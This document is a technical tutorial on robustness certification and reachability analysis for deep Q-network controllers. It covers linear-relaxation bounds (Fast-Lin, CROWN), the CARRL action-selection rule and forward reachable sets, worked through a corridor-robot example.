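# Reachability Analysis and Robustness Certification for Deep Q-Networks in Control

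## Deep Q-networks as controllers and what a certificate claims

A deep Q-network is a neural network that maps an observation to one number for each available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest number. Engineers have trained such networks to balance poles, play Atari games and steer simulated robots among pedestrians. A small error in the observation can change which number is highest, and therefore which action the controller takes. Robustness certification is the attempt to prove what the controller will do when the error in its observation is no larger than a stated amount. Reachability analysis computes the set of states that the system can occupy after one or more steps. Everett (2021) asks the question behind both in the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*: how can anyone certify the safety, performance and robustness of a system that has learned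 its behaviour from data?

### States, actions and Q-values

A small robot crossing a corridor towards its goal, with an obstacle ahead, can advance or wait at each step. Its state is the list of numbers that affect what happens next, such as its own position and the obstacle's position and velocity. The dynamics are the rule, possibly a random one, that gives the next state from the current state and action. Each step also brings a reward, a number that the designers assign to wanted and unwanted outcomes. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) used a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise in its pedestrian simulations. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay.

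The Q-value of an action *a* in a state *s* is the expected sum of discounted future rewards for a controller that starts in *s* and takes *a* first:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(t)\;\Big|\;s(0)=s,\;a(0)=a\right]$$

Here *r(t)* is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step. After the first action, the controller follows its usual rule. If that rule is the best possible, the result is the optimal Q-value, Q*.

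Suppose γ is 0.95 and a robot that advances now through a clear corridor collects its reward of 1 ten steps later. Advancing is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and waiting one step first is worth 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. If the obstacle blocks the way but will move off during the next step, waiting is still worth 0.57, but advancing causes an immediate collision worth −0.25. The right choice depends on where the obstacle is, and advancing by mistake loses far more value (about 0.82) than waiting by mistake (about 0.03).

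Training adjusts the network's weights, the constants that define its calculations, until its outputs approximate these values. "Q-value" can mean either the true quantity or the network's estimate, and Everett and colleagues use it for the estimate. For their analysis, they also assume that the trained network matches Q*, though they acknowledge that in practice the match will not be exact.

### Errors in the observation

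The robot acts on what its sensors report, written ŝ, and the true state *s* may differ. The observation error set contains every state that the true state could be, given ŝ and a stated bound epsilon (ε) on the error. Work on image classifiers usually sets a single epsilon, since all pixels share one scale. A robot's channels do not: an error of 0.1 is about a hand's breadth for a position in metres and nearly six degrees for an angle in radians. Everett and colleagues therefore give each channel its own epsilon and define the set as

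$$\mathcal{B}_p(\hat s,\epsilon)=\{\,s:\;\lVert (s-\hat s)\oslash\epsilon\rVert_p\le 1\,\}$$

where ⊘ divides the error in each channel by that channel's allowance. A channel that the robot knows exactly, such as the location of its own goal, has an epsilon of zero and stays fixed throughout the set.

The subscript *p* selects the norm that combines the scaled errors into one size, which must be at most 1 for the errors to be in the set. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value, so the set is a box. The ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of squares, which gives an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the ℓ1 norm adds the absolute values, which gives a diamond. If the allowances on an obstacle's two coordinates are 0.1 and 0.2 metres, errors of 0.08 and 0.16 metres both scale to 0.8. These errors are inside the box, because their ℓ∞ size is 0.8, but outside the ellipse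 and the diamond, because their ℓ2 size is 1.13 and their ℓ1 size is 1.6. A proof for the box also covers the ellipse and the diamond, because the box contains them.

Errors can come from random noise or from an adversary. The adversary of Everett and colleagues knows the true state and searches the permitted range for an observation that makes the controller choose the action with the lowest Q-value in that state. The two kinds of error give very different test results. If one observation in fifty within the range makes a blocked corridor look clear, uniform noise will fool the robot about once in fifty steps, but an adversary will fool it every time. A proof that holds for every state in the error set covers both cases without assuming anything about probabilities.

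Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite epsilon covers every possible error. Everett and colleagues suggest an epsilon of two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of the errors in one channel. The probability that all errors are covered falls as channels and steps are added. If the errors are independent, it is about 83 per cent for four channels at a single step and about 10 per cent for one channel over fifty steps.

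The assumed error is the epsilon that a controller defends against, and the actual error is the epsilon of the real noise or attack. Designers can set the assumed error freely to make the controller more or less cautious. The proofs hold only if the assumed error set contains the true state.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the robot observes a clear corridor. A proof that it would choose to advance from every state in the error set is an action certificate. Computing the certificate requires only the network's weights and epsilon. It does not show that advancing is a good choice, because a badly trained network that advances on every input would also have a valid action certificate when the robot is facing a wall.

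One can instead prove that an action's estimated value stays above some number, for example that the network values waiting at no less than 0.5 for every state in the error set. The highest-valued action may still change from one state in the set to another. This bound, too, requires only the weights and epsilon, since the weights already reflect the reward and dynamics from training. However, it bounds the network's estimate of future reward, which may differ from the real reward. Everett and colleagues point out that if every network output were within some α of the optimal Q-value, subtracting α would give a bound on real future reward. But they also describe convergence in deep learning as a major open problem, so a trustworthy α is seldom available.

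A bound on total reward covers a whole episode, in which errors recur at every step. One altered action leads to a different state, which produces a different observation with its own error. *CROP* (2021), a paper on certifying reinforcement learning policies, separates the stability of the action at each state from a lower bound on cumulative reward, and describes the bound as harder to certify for this reason. Certifying the bound requires the reward and either a model of the dynamics or the ability to run the system many times. A controller with a high average reward can also have accidents. With the rewards above, a robot that reaches its goal in 95 runs out of 100 and collides in the other five averages about 0.94 before discounting.

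Safety in the strict sense means that the system never enters an unsafe state, such as a collision, regardless of reward. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to prove safety, which is to show that the reachable set from the starting states does not touch the unsafe set. This proof requires a model of the system's dynamics as well as the network's weights. Everett uses the term "neural feedback loop" for a physical system and a neural network controller that act on each other at each step, and warns that any looseness in the bounds on the network's output compounds over time.

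| Claim | Network weights | Error bound | Dynamics | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action does not change | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The action's estimated value stays above a number | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Only through training |
| The total reward stays above a number | Sometimes; running the network can be enough | Needed | A model, or repeated runs | Needed |
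| The system never enters an unsafe state | Needed for reachable sets | Needed if observations can be wrong | Needed, with the starting and unsafe states | Not needed |

Published proofs about a network's outputs are easy to misread as guarantees about the system it controls. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks issue navigation advisories, much as a Q-network selects actions. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that a "clear of conflict" advisory always appears when the intruding aircraft is far enough away. This proof covers the networks' outputs over a range of inputs, but whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move after the advisory.

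### Soundness, completeness and the cost of exact answers

A verification method receives a claim and returns yes, no or "unsure". It is sound if it never declares a false claim proved. It is complete if it always either finds an input that breaks the claim or proves that no such input exists. Many practical methods are sound and conservative. Their bounds err on the safe side, so they fail to prove some true claims. Suppose the network's lowest value for waiting over the error set is 0.57 and a fast method returns a lower bound of 0.50. The method can prove that the value stays above 0.45 but not that it stays above 0.55, even though both claims are true.

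Conservative methods are appealing because exact ones can require so much computation. Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit computes a weighted sum *z* of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs max(0, *z*). A unit is active if *z* is positive and inactive if *z* is negative. Once each unit's status is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard linear programming handles quickly. But *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. The pole-balancing network of Everett and colleagues had two layers of four units, so it had at most 256 combinations. Their pedestrian network had two layers of 64 units, so it had at most 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

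Cleverer search can often avoid most of these combinations, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution (here, an input that breaks the claim) is quick to check, but no known algorithm can find one or rule one out in every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original proof set no limit on the number of digits in the proposed input and incorrectly encoded true and false as real numbers. They repaired both flaws, so the conclusion stands. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. That is discouraging for Q-networks, because comparing two actions amounts to checking a single output, the difference between their Q-values.

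The time needed for exact verification depends heavily on the number of uncertain inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the obvious exact method, which enumerates the regions of input space on which the network is linear. Its running time grows roughly as *n* to the power (ℓ − 1)*d*, for ℓ layers, *d* inputs and at most *n* units in each hidden layer. They proved that no method can be essentially faster in the worst case, given the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logical problems need exponential time. Enumeration is still feasible for some controllers. The pedestrian simulations put errors on only two inputs, the coordinates of the other agent. With the rest held fixed, *d* is 2 and the count is of the order of 64⁴, about 17 million regions, which a computer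 can work through offline. Enumeration is infeasible for an Atari controller if all 28,224 of its pixel inputs may vary.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every ReLU network, even after small random noise is added to every weight. The hard cases therefore do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights that real training would never produce. The theorem leaves open how hard typical trained networks are, and experience with those is more encouraging. Katz and colleagues handled networks of 300 ReLUs because their search could ignore or discard many of the units. But a robot may have to decide within milliseconds, and Everett and colleagues judged exact bounds infeasible in real time for many robotics tasks. They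 used linear relaxation instead, which replaces each undecided ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds.

### Verified and certified

Everett and colleagues distinguish verified robustness from a certificate, two ideas that much of the literature does not clearly separate. They call a network verified robust at a given input if no error within the known set can change its decision. A certificate measures the quality of a solution, even when the best solution is unknown. Their certificate is an upper bound on how much lower the chosen action's Q-value is than that of the best action in the true state, which the robot cannot see.

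In the corridor example, verification can fail while a certificate is still available. If the error set contains both clear and blocked positions, the highest-valued action changes within the set, so verification fails. The robot must still act immediately, and knowing that verification failed does little to help it choose an action. Suppose, however, that the computed lower bound on the value of waiting is 0.50 and that no action's value can exceed 0.62 anywhere in the set. The robot can then wait with a certificate that it is giving up at most 0.12 in value, as estimated by the network. Other authors use "certificate" more broadly for any computed quantity that proves a stated property under stated assumptions. In that sense, a successful verification of the action is also a certificate.

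### Kinds of evidence

Proofs are only one kind of evidence about these controllers. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, however unlikely, while a statistical guarantee holds with a stated confidence and usually rests on many sampled runs. Simulations measure collisions or total reward over a finite number of trials, so they can show how cautious a defence is in practice but cannot rule out a rare failure. Training experiments compare networks trained under different objectives to find which are easier to certify and how much ordinary performance they lose. Case studies apply a method to a simplified model of a particular aircraft or robot. A single counterexample, meaning a state or observation that violates a claim, is enough to refute it, but Manganaris and colleagues caution that a search that finds no counterexample does not guarantee correctness.

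## Proofs about one decision from bounds on Q-values

Suppose the robot in the corridor measures only its distance *s* to the obstacle, in metres, and its Q-network has a single hidden unit:

$$Q(s,\text{advance})=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1),\qquad Q(s,\text{wait})=0.5$$

Advancing is worth nothing at one metre or less, and its value rises steadily beyond that. Waiting is always worth 0.5, and the two values are equal at 1.25 metres. The robot observes 1.4 metres, where advancing is worth 0.8, so an ordinary controller advances. If the observation may be wrong by up to ε, the true distance can be anything from 1.4 − ε to 1.4 + ε, and a proof about the decision needs a lower limit on each action's value over that whole range. The limit can be read off a graph when the network has one input and one unit, but larger networks require a calculation that never overstates it.

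### Intervals through a layer

Interval bound propagation, the simplest such calculation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, working from input to output. It finds the lowest possible weighted sum *z* in a unit by multiplying each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adding up the products and the unit's constant. Swapping the limits gives the highest possible sum. Since a ReLU's output never falls as *z* rises, applying the ReLU to the two limits of *z* gives the limits of its output. When ε is 0.1, *s* lies between 1.3 and 1.5, *z* between 0.3 and 0.5, and the value of advancing between 0.6 and 1.0.

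Interval bounds are sound, but they ignore the fact that units share inputs. For example, a network that subtracts ReLU(*s* − 1) from ReLU(*s*) always outputs exactly 1 over the same distances, 1.3 to 1.5. Interval propagation treats the two units as independent and returns a range from 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 to 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. This slack can grow with each further layer.

### Two lines around an undecided ReLU

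Linear relaxation avoids much of that slack by expressing each unit's limits as linear functions of its input, so that shared terms can cancel. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced a version called Fast-Lin, which sorts the units by the limits *l* and *u* on their weighted sums. If *l* is at least 0, the unit is active throughout the error set and its output is simply *z*. If *u* is at most 0, the unit is inactive and its output is 0. Neither case costs any accuracy. If *l* is negative and *u* positive, the unit is undecided, because the bend in the ReLU's graph falls inside the range. Fast-Lin then encloses the graph between two parallel lines:

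$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at (*l*, 0) and (*u*, *u*). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. That slope is between 0 and 1, so the lower line stays below *z* when *z* is positive and below 0 when *z* is negative.

In the corridor example, the unit stays active until ε reaches 0.4. At ε = 0.6, *z* ranges from −0.2 to 1.0 and the slope is 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83. The lower line reaches −0.17 at the left end, and the output weight of 2 doubles this to −0.33. The true minimum is 0, since a ReLU cannot output a negative number.

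### From the output back to the observation

In a network with *m* layers, layer *k* has weights *W*⁽ᵏ⁾ and biases *b*⁽ᵏ⁾. Fast-Lin works back from the Q-values to the observation, multiplying by each layer's weights and by a diagonal matrix *D* of slopes. The slope is 1 for an active unit, 0 for an inactive one and *u*/(*u* − *l*) for an undecided one.

$$A^{(k-1)}=A^{(k)}W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)},\qquad A^{(m)}=I,\quad D^{(0)}=I$$

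The sign of the accumulated weight determines which line to use. For a lower bound on a Q-value, a unit with a positive weight takes its lower line. A unit with a negative weight takes its upper line, because a larger output from that unit pulls the Q-value down. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the network's value for action *j* anywhere in the error set:

$$\bar Q_l(s,a_j)=A^{(0)}_{j,:}\,s+\Gamma_j,\qquad \Gamma_j=b^{(m)}_j+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}\left(b^{(k)}-H^{(k)}_{:,j}\right)$$

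The correction *H* equals *l* for an undecided unit with a negative accumulated weight, and 0 for every other unit. Because the two lines that bound a unit are parallel, the weights are accumulated only once for both the lower and the upper bound.

It remains to find the lowest point of this linear function over the error set. Write the error in each channel as that channel's allowance times a number *yᵢ*, where the *ℓp* norm of *y* is at most 1. The minimum then has a closed form, which Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derived for a separate epsilon in each channel:

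$$Q_l(\hat s,a_j)=A^{(0)}_{j,:}\,\hat s-\lVert\epsilon\odot A^{(0)}_{j,:}\rVert_q+\Gamma_j,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here ⊙ multiplies channel by channel, and the *ℓq* norm is the dual of the *ℓp* norm, so it gives the largest change an error of *ℓp* size 1 can cause. For a box, the worst error moves every channel to its limit in the harmful direction, so the changes add up and *q* is 1. For a diamond, the worst error falls entirely on the most damaging channel, so only the largest change counts.

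Suppose the accumulated weights on an obstacle's two coordinates are 3 and −1 and the allowances are 0.1 and 0.2 metres. The scaled weights are 0.3 and −0.2, so the bound falls by 0.5 for the box, 0.36 for the ellipse and 0.3 for the diamond. A single epsilon covering both coordinates would have to be 0.2, which would lower the bound for the box by 0.8.

The slopes depend on the limits *l* and *u* for every hidden unit, so the method computes these limits in stages. The first layer's sums are linear in the observation, so the closed form gives their limits exactly, and those limits fix the first layer's slopes. The method then bounds the second layer's sums by working back from them to the observation, as it would for outputs, and repeats this for each later layer until it reaches the Q-values. The corridor network needs only one stage. At ε = 0.1 the accumulated weight is 2, and the bound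 is 2 × 1.4 − 0.2 − 2 = 0.6.

### How the bounds loosen as epsilon grows

A larger ε lowers the bound in two ways. It admits worse states, which also lowers the true minimum. It also leaves more units undecided and widens the gap between their limits, which adds error from the method itself. In the corridor example, only the first effect is present up to ε = 0.4, so the bound of 0.8 − 2ε is exact. Above that, the true minimum stays at 0, but the Fast-Lin bound is (0.16 − ε²)/ε, which is −0.33 at ε = 0.6 and −0.84 at ε = 1.

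Everett and colleagues saw the same pattern in their pedestrian network, where they could sample the true Q-values densely because only two coordinates were uncertain. The bounds were close to the samples for the smallest error set, and looser but still useful with allowances of 0.1 and 0.2 metres. For the largest set, the lowest sampled Q-value of the sharpest right turn was 0.3, and the lower bound was 0.16.

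One remedy is to cut the error set into pieces, bound each piece and keep the lowest result. At ε = 0.6, cutting the corridor range in half raises the bound from −0.33 to −0.27. Halving the piece with the lowest bound then raises it to −0.13, and doing so again raises it to −0.07. For a general network, Everett describes choosing the cuts by sampling some true outputs and then splitting the piece whose bounds extend furthest beyond the samples. Halving the range of every input once produces 2ⁿ pieces for *n* inputs, so the approach suits controllers with few uncertain inputs.

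### Tighter methods and their cost

The lower line need not be parallel to the upper one, because any line *az* with *a* between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which sets *a* to 1 if *u* is at least as large as |*l*| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. On image classifiers with four and seven layers of 1,024 units, it certified error radii 19 to 26 per cent larger on average than Fast-Lin did, in roughly twice the time. The amount of computation grows as *m*²*n*³ for *m* layers of *n* units.

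The smallest area does not always give the best bound. At ε = 0.6 in the corridor, *u* is 1.0 and |*l*| is 0.2, so CROWN sets *a* to 1. This line is tight wherever *z* is positive, but the minimum occurs at the left end of the range, where the line is 0.2 too low. The bound is therefore −0.4, which is worse than Fast-Lin's. Plain intervals give the exact answer, 0, and so would CROWN with *a* set to 0. All of these bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute several and keep the highest.

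An exact solver based on mixed-integer programming gives each undecided unit a variable that must be either 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and searches the combinations. If the variable may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program. The permitted outputs of each undecided unit then fill the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the line that joins its ends. Since this triangle lies on or above every valid lower line, the full linear program gives bounds at least as tight as those from Fast-Lin or CROWN when all three start from the same limits on the hidden units. However, it needs a solver, whereas Fast-Lin and CROWN need only matrix multiplication.

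| Method | Treatment of an undecided ReLU | Bound on advancing at ε = 0.6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Lower and upper limits only | 0 | About two runs of the network |
| Fast-Lin | Two parallel lines | −0.33 | Matrix products, repeated for each layer |
| CROWN | Two lines with separate slopes | −0.40 | About twice that of Fast-Lin |
| Full linear program | A triangle | 0 | A solver run for each bound |
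| Exact solver | Active and inactive cases | 0 | Exponential in the worst case |

Methods lower in the table usually give tighter bounds, apart from reversals like the ones in the corridor, but the size of the gain varies. Weng and colleagues measured the average radius that each method could certify for a small digit classifier with 20 units per layer. For box-shaped errors, the exact radius was 0.078. Fast-Lin certified 0.031, and solving the full linear program raised that only to 0.032.

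In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues found the same on a much larger scale. They spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the full relaxation exactly for image classifiers, but this did little to close the gap between the certified radii and the smallest errors an attack could exploit. They concluded that the whole family of methods faces an inherent barrier.

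Two units are enough to show where the loss comes from. The difference ReLU(*s* − 1) − ReLU(*s* − 1.5) is never negative for distances *s* between 0 and 2 metres. Because the second unit has a negative weight, the linear program may place its output on the upper line, which is at 0.25 when *s* is 1. The true output there is 0, so the program returns a lower bound of −0.25. No choice of lower line can remove this error, but splitting the second unit into its active and inactive cases gives the exact minimum of 0.

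*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation of single units that is tighter than this barrier allows. On image classifiers, its fast version outperformed the best possible algorithm subject to the barrier. Everett's 2021 overview also lists relaxations that cover several units at once and others based on semidefinite programming, both of which are tighter but slower. More recent tools combine these ideas. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, optimises the slope of each lower line and splits undecided units into cases when the bound is still too loose.

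Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln *n* of the true one on every network with *n* units when the error set is diamond-shaped.

### Taking the action with the highest lower bound

Since a robot has to act even when verification fails, Lütjens and colleagues used the bounds to choose the action, in an algorithm called CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), and Everett and colleagues later extended it with formal claims about the choice. CARRL leaves the trained network unchanged. At each step it computes *Q_l*, the Fast-Lin lower bound, for every action and takes the action with the highest one:

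$$a_{\text{CARRL}}=\arg\max_{a}\;Q_l(\hat s,a)$$

For the pedestrian network with 11 actions, this took just under two milliseconds per decision on average.

In the corridor, the lower bound for waiting is always 0.5. The lower bound for advancing is 0.8 with no assumed error, 0.6 at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 at ε = 0.2. The choice changes from advancing to waiting at ε = 0.15.

| ε | Bounds on advancing | CARRL's choice | Certified limit on loss | Largest possible loss |
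|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 0.8 | Advance | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | Advance | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Wait | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.33 to 2.0 | Wait | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Here, loss means the gap in estimated value between the chosen action and the best action in the true state. Everett and colleagues make three claims about CARRL's choices, all assuming that the error set contains the true state. The claims concern the network's estimates, so they don't account for errors in the learned Q-values.

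#### Avoiding a bad action

Suppose one action is worth *q* or less in at least one state in the error set, and another is worth more than *q* in every state in the set. The first action's worst-case value is then at most *q* and the second's is above *q*, so a controller that compares exact worst-case values will not take the first. At ε = 0.2, advancing is worth only 0.4 if the true distance is 1.2 metres, while waiting is worth 0.5 at every distance in the set, so the controller does not advance. An ordinary Q-network, which uses only the observed distance of 1.4 metres, advances.

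Everett and colleagues state this claim for exact minima. It also holds for CARRL if the alternative's computed bound is above *q* too, because the bad action's computed bound cannot exceed its true minimum. Otherwise it can fail. For example, if waiting is instead worth −0.1 and ε is 0.6, advancing is worth at least 0 everywhere in the set, so it is always better than waiting. But the Fast-Lin bound for advancing is −0.33, which is below −0.1, so CARRL waits.

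#### Matching the exact robust choice

CARRL takes the same action as the exact worst-case rule if a single strictly increasing function maps every action's true minimum to its computed bound, because such a function preserves the ranking of the actions. (Everett and colleagues write "strictly monotonic", but a decreasing function would reverse the ranking.) For example, all the bounds could be too low by 0.2 without changing any decision. CARRL can choose a different action when one action's bound is looser than another's.

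The condition is hard to check in general because it depends on the unknown minima. It certainly holds if each ReLU is either always active or always inactive over the error set, since the network is then linear there and the bounds are exact. This is the case in the corridor for ε up to 0.4. Somewhat loose bounds can also be harmless. In the pedestrian simulations, CARRL and the full linear program chose the same action in more than 99 per cent of steps for ε below 0.1.

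#### Bounding the loss

The third claim is the certificate itself, a limit on the loss in the true state *s*. With *Q_u* for the upper bound, computed in the same way as *Q_l*:

$$0\;\le\;\max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_{\text{CARRL}})\;\le\;\max_a Q_u(\hat s,a)-Q_l(\hat s,a_{\text{CARRL}})$$

The left inequality holds because no action can have a higher value than the best one. The right inequality holds because the true state is in the error set, so the best action's value there is at most the highest upper bound, and the chosen action's value is at least its own lower bound. The difference between the two values is therefore at most the highest upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound.

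At ε = 0.1 this limit is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, although the actual loss is zero because advancing is the best action at every distance in the set. The 1.0 is the value of advancing at 1.5 metres and the 0.6 is its value at 1.3 metres, but the robot cannot be at both distances at once. The limit is too high partly because the formula compares the chosen action with itself. If the maximum covers only the other actions, the difference becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the loss must be zero.

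### Proving that the action does not change

Leaving out the chosen action is not always enough. If the corridor network had a third action, creeping forward, with value 1.5 ReLU(*s* − 1), that value would range from 0.45 to 0.75 at ε = 0.1, overlapping the range of 0.6 to 1.0 for advancing. Bounding the two values separately would therefore allow a loss of up to 0.15. But advancing has a higher value than creeping whenever *s* is greater than 1, because both depend on the same hidden unit and advancing has the larger weight.

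Weng and colleagues describe how to fix this for image classifiers by bounding the difference between two outputs directly. This difference is the output of a network whose final weights are those of one action minus those of the other. The Q-value of advancing minus that of creeping is 0.5 ReLU(*s* − 1), which is at least 0.15 in the error set. The Q-value of advancing minus that of waiting is 2 ReLU(*s* − 1) − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. Both lower bounds are positive, which gives an action certificate, a proof that the controller advances for every observation in the set. A controller with 11 actions needs ten such differences, one for each alternative to the chosen action.

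The same calculation can find the largest epsilon for which an action is certain. Weng and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, use binary search, raising epsilon when the lowest difference is positive and reducing it otherwise. For the choice between advancing and waiting in the corridor, the largest such epsilon is 0.15.

If an action certificate proves that one action is better than every other at each state in the set, that action also has the highest exact minimum. At the state where it is worth least, every other action is worth even less, so their minimums are lower. However, the action with the highest minimum may not be best at every state. Suppose one action is worth 1.0 in the first possible state and 0.6 in the second, while another is worth 0.5 and 0.7. The worst-case rule chooses the first action because its minimum is 0.6 rather than 0.5, but no action certificate exists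 because the other action is better in the second state.

When no certificate exists, the worst-case rule is only one reasonable way to choose. At ε = 0.2, CARRL waits because waiting has the higher lower bound, 0.5 against 0.4. If the obstacle is really 1.6 metres away, waiting gives up 0.7. Advancing gives up at most 0.1, when the obstacle is 1.2 metres away. A designer who wanted to limit the largest loss would advance. The limit in Everett and colleagues' third claim doesn't show this, because it is 0.7 for waiting and 0.8 for advancing. It always favours the action with the highest lower bound, because it subtracts each action's lower bound from the same number. Bounds on the difference between the two Q-values give the true figures of 0.7 and 0.1.

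Caution makes more sense when a low value represents a collision, and designers can increase it further with a variant from Everett and colleagues that subtracts a penalty from each action's worst-case value. The penalty is a constant λ times the width of the action's range of values. At ε = 0.1, the range for advancing has a width of 0.4 and the range for waiting has a width of zero, so the variant waits if λ is above 0.25, even though advancing is certain to be better. If λ is very large, the variant chooses the action with the narrowest range, however low its values are.

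The bounds also work for networks that output a preference score for each discrete action instead of a Q-value. Everett and colleagues apply the same rule to these networks, choosing the action with the highest lower bound. An action certificate still means the same thing, but a limit on the loss is no longer in units of reward, because preference scores are not.

### Ties and observations near a switching point

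If the robot observes exactly 1.25 metres, advancing and waiting are both worth 0.5. Any error set of positive size then contains shorter distances at which waiting is better and longer ones at which advancing is better. Because the better action changes within the set, no sound method, not even an exact solver, can certify either action for any epsilon above zero.

The largest radius that can be certified shrinks as the observation approaches a switching point. In the corridor, the difference between the two values changes by 2 per metre, so that radius is the difference at the observation divided by 2. This gives 0.15 metres at an observation of 1.4 and 0.01 metres at 1.26. Any controller that takes more than one action over a connected range of observations has switching points. A ReLU network's outputs vary continuously, so the difference between two actions' values must pass through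 zero before the better action changes. Training can move these points or make the values diverge more sharply on either side, but it cannot remove them from such a controller.

A failed action certificate near a switching point often matters little. At an observed 1.25 metres with ε = 0.05, advancing has a value between 0.4 and 0.6 and waiting has a value of 0.5, so either choice loses at most 0.1. The possible loss is larger where the values change more steeply. If the network's estimate for advancing fell from 0.6 to −0.25 within a few centimetres, as it might at the edge of a collision, an equally small error could lead to a loss of 0.75, because waiting would still have a value of 0.5.

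Two actions can tie without the controller switching between them. If waiting were worth 0, both actions would be worth 0 at every distance up to one metre. A controller that always waits in a tie would then wait throughout that range, but a test that requires a strictly positive difference would fail to certify it. The test can account for the tie rule by requiring a difference of at least zero against actions that the chosen action beats in a tie, and a positive difference against the rest. A proof that relies on a tie has no margin, so even slight looseness in the bound or rounding in the arithmetic can make it fail.

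CARRL also has switching points, but they differ from the ordinary Q-network's. The ordinary network advances when it observes more than 1.25 metres, while CARRL with ε = 0.1 advances only when it observes more than 1.35. If the true distance is 1.2 metres, the robot may observe 1.3, in which case the ordinary network advances by mistake and CARRL waits. If the true distance is 1.4 metres, every possible observation is above 1.25, so the ordinary network always advances, but CARRL advances or waits depending on the error. CARRL's action can therefore be more sensitive to noise than the ordinary network's. In this example, the bound guarantees that the true distance is more than 1.25 metres whenever CARRL advances.

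## Proofs about trajectories from forward reachable sets

An action certificate covers a single decision, but the robot in the corridor makes a new one at every step, from a new position and with a new sensor error. A proof that it never hits the obstacle must cover the whole sequence of decisions, so it has to account for the dynamics as well as the network. Suppose that advancing moves the robot 0.3 metres closer to the obstacle and waiting leaves the distance unchanged. The robot starts between 1.4 and 1.6 metres away, each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, and the Q-network selects "advance" whenever the reading exceeds 1.25 metres.

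Every possible first reading is at least 1.3, so the robot advances, and after one step it is between 1.1 and 1.3 metres away. Its next reading can be anything from 1.0 to 1.4, and both actions are now possible. A robot more than 1.15 metres away can receive a reading above 1.25 and advance, which brings it to between 0.85 and 1.0 metres. From any distance in the range, it can also receive a reading of 1.25 or less and wait. After two steps, the set of possible distances is

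$$(0.85,\,1.0]\;\cup\;[1.1,\,1.3]$$

where the round bracket leaves out 0.85 itself. In the nearer interval no reading can exceed 1.1, so the robot waits there. The farther interval produces the same two outcomes as before. The set is therefore the same at every later step, which proves that the robot always stays more than 0.85 metres from the obstacle, however long it runs. With a perfect sensor it would advance only from true distances above 1.25 metres, and would always stay more than 0.95 metres away. The sensor error costs 0.1 metres of clearance.

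### The recursion and the reach-avoid test

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define forward reachable sets by a recursion. If *f*(*x*; π) is the next state when the controller π acts in state *x*, and 𝒳₀ is the set of starting states, then

$$\mathcal{R}_0=\mathcal{X}_0,\qquad \mathcal{R}_{t+1}=f(\mathcal{R}_t;\pi)$$

When there is noise, *f* gives every next state that some permitted error could produce.

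A reach-avoid test compares these sets with a goal set 𝒢 and with avoid sets 𝒜ₜ, which can change from step to step because obstacles move. The system passes over *N* steps if

$$\mathcal{R}_N\subseteq\mathcal{G}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{R}_t\cap\mathcal{A}_t=\emptyset\ \text{ for } t=0,\dots,N$$

Suppose the robot must be within 1.3 metres of the obstacle after two steps and must never be closer than 0.8 metres. It meets both requirements. If the minimum distance were 0.9 metres, it would fail, because it really can end up at 0.86 metres.

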